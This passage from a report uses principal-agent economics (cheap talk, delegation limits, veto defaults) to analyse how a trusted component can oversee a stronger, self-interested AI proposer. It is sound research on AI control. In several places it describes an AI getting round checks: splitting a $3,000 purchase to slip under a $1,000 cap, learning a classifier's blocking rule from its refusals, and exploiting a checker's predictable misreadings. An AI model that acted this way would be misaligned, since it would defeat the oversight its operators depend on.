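The comparison at fixed error rates assumed that the strong component proposes the same actions whatever check it faces. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a proposer with its own aims will adjust its proposals depending on who decides. Suppose an AI system that buys supplies for a company wants to spend more than the company would like, and a trusted component blocks every purchase over $1,000. On past records, this check might have caught 90% of the wasteful purchases. Once the system knows the limit, it can split a $3,000 purchase into four of $750, so the designer can no longer use the 90% figure to predict how much waste the check will catch.

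The buyer would respond differently if the trusted component cut every order by 10% instead of blocking the large ones. The buyer could then order about 11% more to offset the cut. Researchers have found that language models can change their behaviour in response to oversight, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

Economists have studied how authority changes what a self-interested proposer does for more than forty years. They have looked at companies and parliaments, where the people in charge depend on others who know more and want something slightly different. Their results are about people and apply to AI only by analogy.

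### An informed agent with a bias

In the economists' model, an agent knows something that a principal needs to know. ("Agent" here means any informed party, not just an AI agent.) The strong component corresponds to the agent and the trusted component to the principal. Both care about a single decision, a number *p*. The best decision for the principal is ω, called the state, which only the agent can observe. As far as the principal knows, ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent would prefer ω + *b*, where *b* is its bias, and the principal knows *b*. Their losses are

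principal: (*p* − ω)²

agent: (*p* − ω − *b*)²

For example, an AI system might decide how much computing capacity a company rents each day, from none (0) to the most it can afford (1). The system can forecast demand, but the trusted component can't. If training penalised the system more for running short than for waste, it might always prefer to rent 0.1 more than the company needs.

Economists compare three arrangements. In the first, the agent decides, as it would with no check. In the second, the principal decides after hearing from the agent, as under final authority or editing. In the third, a veto, the agent proposes a decision that the principal may only accept or refuse. Advice fits the first arrangement if the trusted component advises the strong component, and the second if it advises a person who then chooses the action.

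### Letting the agent decide or keeping the decision

If the agent decides, it chooses ω + *b*, and the principal's loss is *b*² in every state. With a bias of 0.1 the loss is 0.01.

A principal who keeps the decision and knows the agent's bias can't correct for it just by subtracting 0.1 from whatever the agent asks for, because the agent can respond by asking for 0.2 too much. The principal then has to subtract 0.2, and the agent asks for still more, so the principal can't believe any exact figure. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the agent in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the state.

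With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two ranges, divided at 0.3. The principal chooses the midpoint of whichever range the agent reports, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the upper. An agent in state 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two decisions, so it has no reason to prefer either report. If the ranges were divided at 0.5 instead, the decisions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and an agent in state 0.45, which wants 0.55, would falsely report the upper range.

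With *N* ranges, the principal's average loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

where the largest possible *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. The first term is the loss from knowing only which of *N* equal ranges contains the state. The second is the extra loss because the bias makes the ranges unequal.

At a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from letting the agent decide. At 0.3, even two ranges are impossible, so the principal ignores the agent and always chooses 0.5. The loss is then 0.083, slightly less than the 0.090 from letting the agent decide.

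A principal that delegates accepts the agent's bias, while one that keeps the decision loses much of the agent's information. In this example, delegation is better whenever the agent can communicate anything at all. The loss from delegating is *b*². The loss from keeping the decision is *b*² + 1/48 with two ranges, and with more ranges the bias term alone exceeds *b*². Keeping the decision is better only when the bias is above about 0.289, and by then the principal learns nothing from the agent.

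*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) found that a principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the trusted component already knew tomorrow's demand to within a range of 0.2, ignoring the agent would produce a loss of only 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, and a bias of 0.1 would be too large to justify delegation. Giving the trusted component final authority therefore makes sense when it can nearly do the job by itself, or when the strong component's aims are far from the company's.

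### Setting a limit in advance

Bengt Holmström, who began this line of research on delegation, studied principals who set limits in advance and let the agent choose freely within them. In the standard example, the best limit is a maximum of 1 − *b*. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other binding rule does better for the principal, even one that makes some decisions at random.

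With a bias of 0.1, the system that rents capacity could order any amount up to 0.9. It would still order 0.1 too much in states below 0.8. In higher states it would order 0.9, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little but right on average. The principal's loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3 for biases up to one half.

| Bias | Agent decides | Principal decides after hearing the agent | Agent decides up to a limit of 1 − *b* |
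|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The limit helps most in the middle of the table, where the agent's bias is serious but its information is still valuable. The limit falls as the bias grows, so an agent with aims closer to the principal's gets more freedom, which economists call the ally principle.

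The limit works only if the principal keeps to it. When the agent orders 0.5, the principal can infer that the company needs 0.4 and would like to correct the order. If the agent expects corrections, it will exaggerate, and the principal will again learn only a range for what the company needs. People find it hard to keep to such a limit, but a program with a fixed spending cap can't reconsider. A language model told to judge every order on its merits does, so a cleverer trusted component could get less honest proposals than a simple cap would.

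Li and Li (2013) studied a partial commitment, in which the principal can promise only to choose from a restricted set of decisions after hearing the agent. In the best such arrangement, every decision left in the set is somewhat closer to the agent's preference than the principal would like when choosing. The agent then communicates more, and the principal can do better than by delegating. An editor that could choose only from a few preset versions of an action would be roughly equivalent.

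### What happens after a refusal

Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, distinguishes the three arrangements by what the principal can replace a rejected proposal with. If the principal can choose any replacement, the agent's proposal is only advice. If no replacement is available, the agent decides. Under a veto, the only replacement is the default, called the fallback in this report.

With the right default, a veto gives the same result as the best limit. For a bias of 0.1, that default is 0.9. If the agent orders 0.5, the principal infers that the company needs 0.4 but accepts, because refusing would mean renting 0.9. If the agent orders 0.95, the principal refuses and the company rents 0.9. The principal doesn't have to promise to accept moderate orders, since the default makes refusing them unattractive, so the agent can order exactly what it wants up to 0.9. Mylovanov also shows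 that this would no longer work if the principal had a second, lower replacement in the agent's usual range. The principal would use it to correct the agent's bias, and the agent would stop revealing what it knows.

In most office software nothing happens by default, which in this example means a default of 0, and this changes what the agent proposes. Suppose the company needs 0.05 and the agent orders 0.15, which is what it wants. A principal who could infer the true need would refuse, because 0 is closer to 0.05 than 0.15 is. In one equilibrium of this game, the company rents nothing whenever it needs less than 0.1. When it needs between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent always orders 0.4, and the principal accepts because it can't tell these cases apart. Above 0.3, the agent orders 0.1 more than the company needs, as before. The principal's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.010 for letting the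 agent decide and 0.0087 for a veto with a default of 0.9. The 0.016 is only an illustration, because the game has other equilibria, some of them better for the principal.

Dessein concluded that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. For a fixed default *p*₀ in the standard example, Mylovanov restates the condition under which full delegation beats a veto as

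*b* ≤ (1 − *p*₀)/3

Delegation is better than a veto for any bias up to a third when the default is 0, but only up to 0.1 when the default is 0.7. For larger biases, the veto is better if the principal is not too risk-averse.

Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion using a different model. In that model, a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop poor projects it would otherwise carry out and such projects are common enough. Mylovanov attributes the disagreement to the default, which is what happens after a refusal. When the principal can choose the default, a veto need not be worse than any other arrangement.

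Marino's result suggests that the power to reject proposals can deter bad ones, a benefit that a log of blocked actions would not record. A coding agent that knows a test will reject sloppy work may never submit any. The test would then block very little, and a designer who counted only blocks might remove it as useless.

A veto protects people only if inaction is safe. In these models, the default also affects what the agent asks for, and the two considerations can conflict. A default of 0.9 encourages honest orders, but few companies would want to rent nearly the maximum when an order is refused. A fixed limit avoids this problem when the designer can write one.

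A designer often can't list everything the agent may do. Mylovanov points out that a veto has the advantage of needing only a default instead of such a list. Mylovanov quotes Justice White of the US Supreme Court, who warned in 1983 that without a veto over the agencies it creates, Congress faced the "hopeless task" of writing laws for endless special circumstances. Trying to list every safe command for a coding agent presents the same difficulty.

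A veto can also prevent unauthorised acts for which the principal is legally responsible. A member of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued an unofficial opinion that a company's product was unsafe. A competitor used the opinion to discourage sales, and the company went out of business. The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, because outsiders could reasonably think the member had authority. Afterwards the society required someone who had not helped write an opinion to approve it. A company that lets an AI agent write to customers in its name has a similar reason to check the messages first.

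### An agent that always wants the same thing

In the standard example, the agent wants more when the principal needs more, but a financial adviser who earns commission may recommend the same product whatever the customer needs. Limiting which products such an adviser can choose reveals nothing about the customer's needs, because the adviser always picks the permitted product with the highest commission. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, prove that the principal's best arrangement is then a veto, often used at random, if the principal is more risk-averse than the agent when choosing among the new options.

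In one example, a policy maker can keep the current policy or adopt a mild or an aggressive new one. Two states are equally likely, and each new policy suits one of them. A suitable new policy is worth 1 to the policy maker, an unsuitable one −3, and the current policy 0. The adviser knows the state but values the aggressive policy at 2, the mild one at 1 and the current one at 0 in either state. If the policy maker lets the adviser decide, the adviser always chooses the aggressive policy, and the policy maker's average payoff is −1.

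Suppose the policy maker instead promises to approve every mild proposal and to veto aggressive ones half the time. The adviser expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal, so it loses nothing by being honest. If the adviser is honest, the policy maker gets 1 in the mild state and an average of 0.5 in the aggressive state, or 0.75 overall.

The policy maker must commit to these odds in advance. Once the adviser is honest, every veto rejects a good policy, so a policy maker who judged each case separately would stop vetoing, and the adviser would go back to proposing the aggressive policy every time. A veto also helps only if the policy maker can tolerate the current policy. In a version where the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the adviser values the current policy at 0, the policy maker's loss from keeping that policy must be below 0.75. Otherwise the policy maker should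 ignore the adviser and choose a policy of 0.5.

A computer can reliably follow a rule of blocking half of all aggressive proposals, but the designer would have to know the adviser's preferences very precisely for the rule to work. If the adviser valued the aggressive policy at 2.1, proposing it would be worth 1.05, so the adviser would always propose it, and the policy maker's average payoff would fall from 0.75 to −0.5. At 1.9, the adviser would always propose the mild policy, and the payoff would be −1. Nobody can measure an AI system's preferences that accurately, so random vetoes are a poor way to make one honest.

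### When the party with the veto knows more

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies the opposite situation, in which the party with the veto has the private information. The status quo is 0 and the proposer wants 1. The vetoer's ideal decision is different, and the proposer doesn't know what it is. The proposer can offer a menu of options, and the vetoer picks one or rejects them all.

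Suppose the other party's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the proposer's loss is the squared distance from 1. If the proposer offers only 1, the other party rejects it whenever their ideal is below 1/2, so the proposer's average loss is 1/2. If the proposer offers everything from 0 to 1, the other party picks their own ideal, and the average loss is 1/3. The proposer does better by giving up most of the choice because a rejection would give it a loss of 1.

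Veto bargaining reverses the ally principle. In Holmström's kind of delegation, a principal gives more freedom to an agent with similar aims so the agent can use its knowledge. A proposer facing a veto offers the other party a choice only to avoid a rejection, so it offers less choice when the other party is likely to agree.

This model fits the branch-deletion case when the user has the veto, because the user knows which branches the request was about. An agent that expected a refusal might let the user choose whether to delete only the local branches, only the ones on the server, or both. An agent confident of approval might offer only the command it preferred, even if the user would have chosen something else from a longer list. Designers who want users to have a choice of commands may therefore have to require the agent to offer alternatives.

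A classifier has private information too if the agent doesn't know its rule for what to block. The agent might then propose more moderate actions. But each refusal reveals a little more of the rule, so an agent that makes hundreds of proposals could learn most of it.

### How far the analogy holds

The principal in the standard example knows the size of the agent's bias, but an AI system's bias is unknown and may vary from task to task. For the same average bias, variation increases the expected loss from delegation, because that loss is the average of *b*², not the square of the average bias. A bias of 0.05 on every task gives an expected loss of 0.0025. A bias of zero on nine tasks in ten and 0.5 on the tenth has the same average but gives an expected loss of 0.025, ten times as much. If the tests omit the tenth kind of task, the designer will see no bias.

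An agent whose bias is uncertain can still be informative in one direction. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the principal doesn't know whether the agent is biased. An agent that shares the principal's aims can reveal low states exactly, presumably because an agent that wants a higher decision has no reason to report a low state. By the same reasoning, an AI system that tends to do too much is more believable when it recommends doing nothing.

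The direction of the bias may also vary. An agent may aim too high when the state is low and too low when it is high, as a system would if it rented close to the average amount of capacity every day to avoid large errors. Mylovanov's result about vetoes fails for such an agent, because some limits have results that a veto can't reproduce with any default.

The model also assumes that the principal understands every proposal and draws the right conclusion from it. A weak trusted component may not understand what a long script does. Some misreading can help, though. Blume and colleagues found that a small chance of random error in the agent's messages can improve the outcome for almost every level of bias in the standard example. They cite an older illustration by Roger Myerson, in which the sender's carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender uses the pigeon in only one of two states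 of the world, so when no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. That doubt can allow communication that a reliable messenger would have prevented.

Unlike random noise, a trusted component's errors depend on what the proposer writes, since it will misread some kinds of command far more often than others. A self-interested proposer that learned which kinds it misreads could exploit them, so a result about random noise gives no reason to accept a checker whose errors are predictable.

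Finally, squared loss on a scale from 0 to 1 can't represent a disaster, because no decision can lose more than 1. In the example with a bias of 0.1, letting the agent decide lowers the average loss per decision by about 0.021 compared with keeping the decision. Suppose delegation also adds a small risk of a disaster with a loss of 1,000, which keeping the decision would prevent. Delegation is then worse if the disaster happens more than about once in 48,000 decisions, and a clean record over a few thousand test tasks can't rule out a rate that low. The case for delegation is therefore much stronger for decisions whose worst outcome is limited. The system that rents computing capacity could choose any amount up to a cap, but a command to delete the company's data would still need approval.
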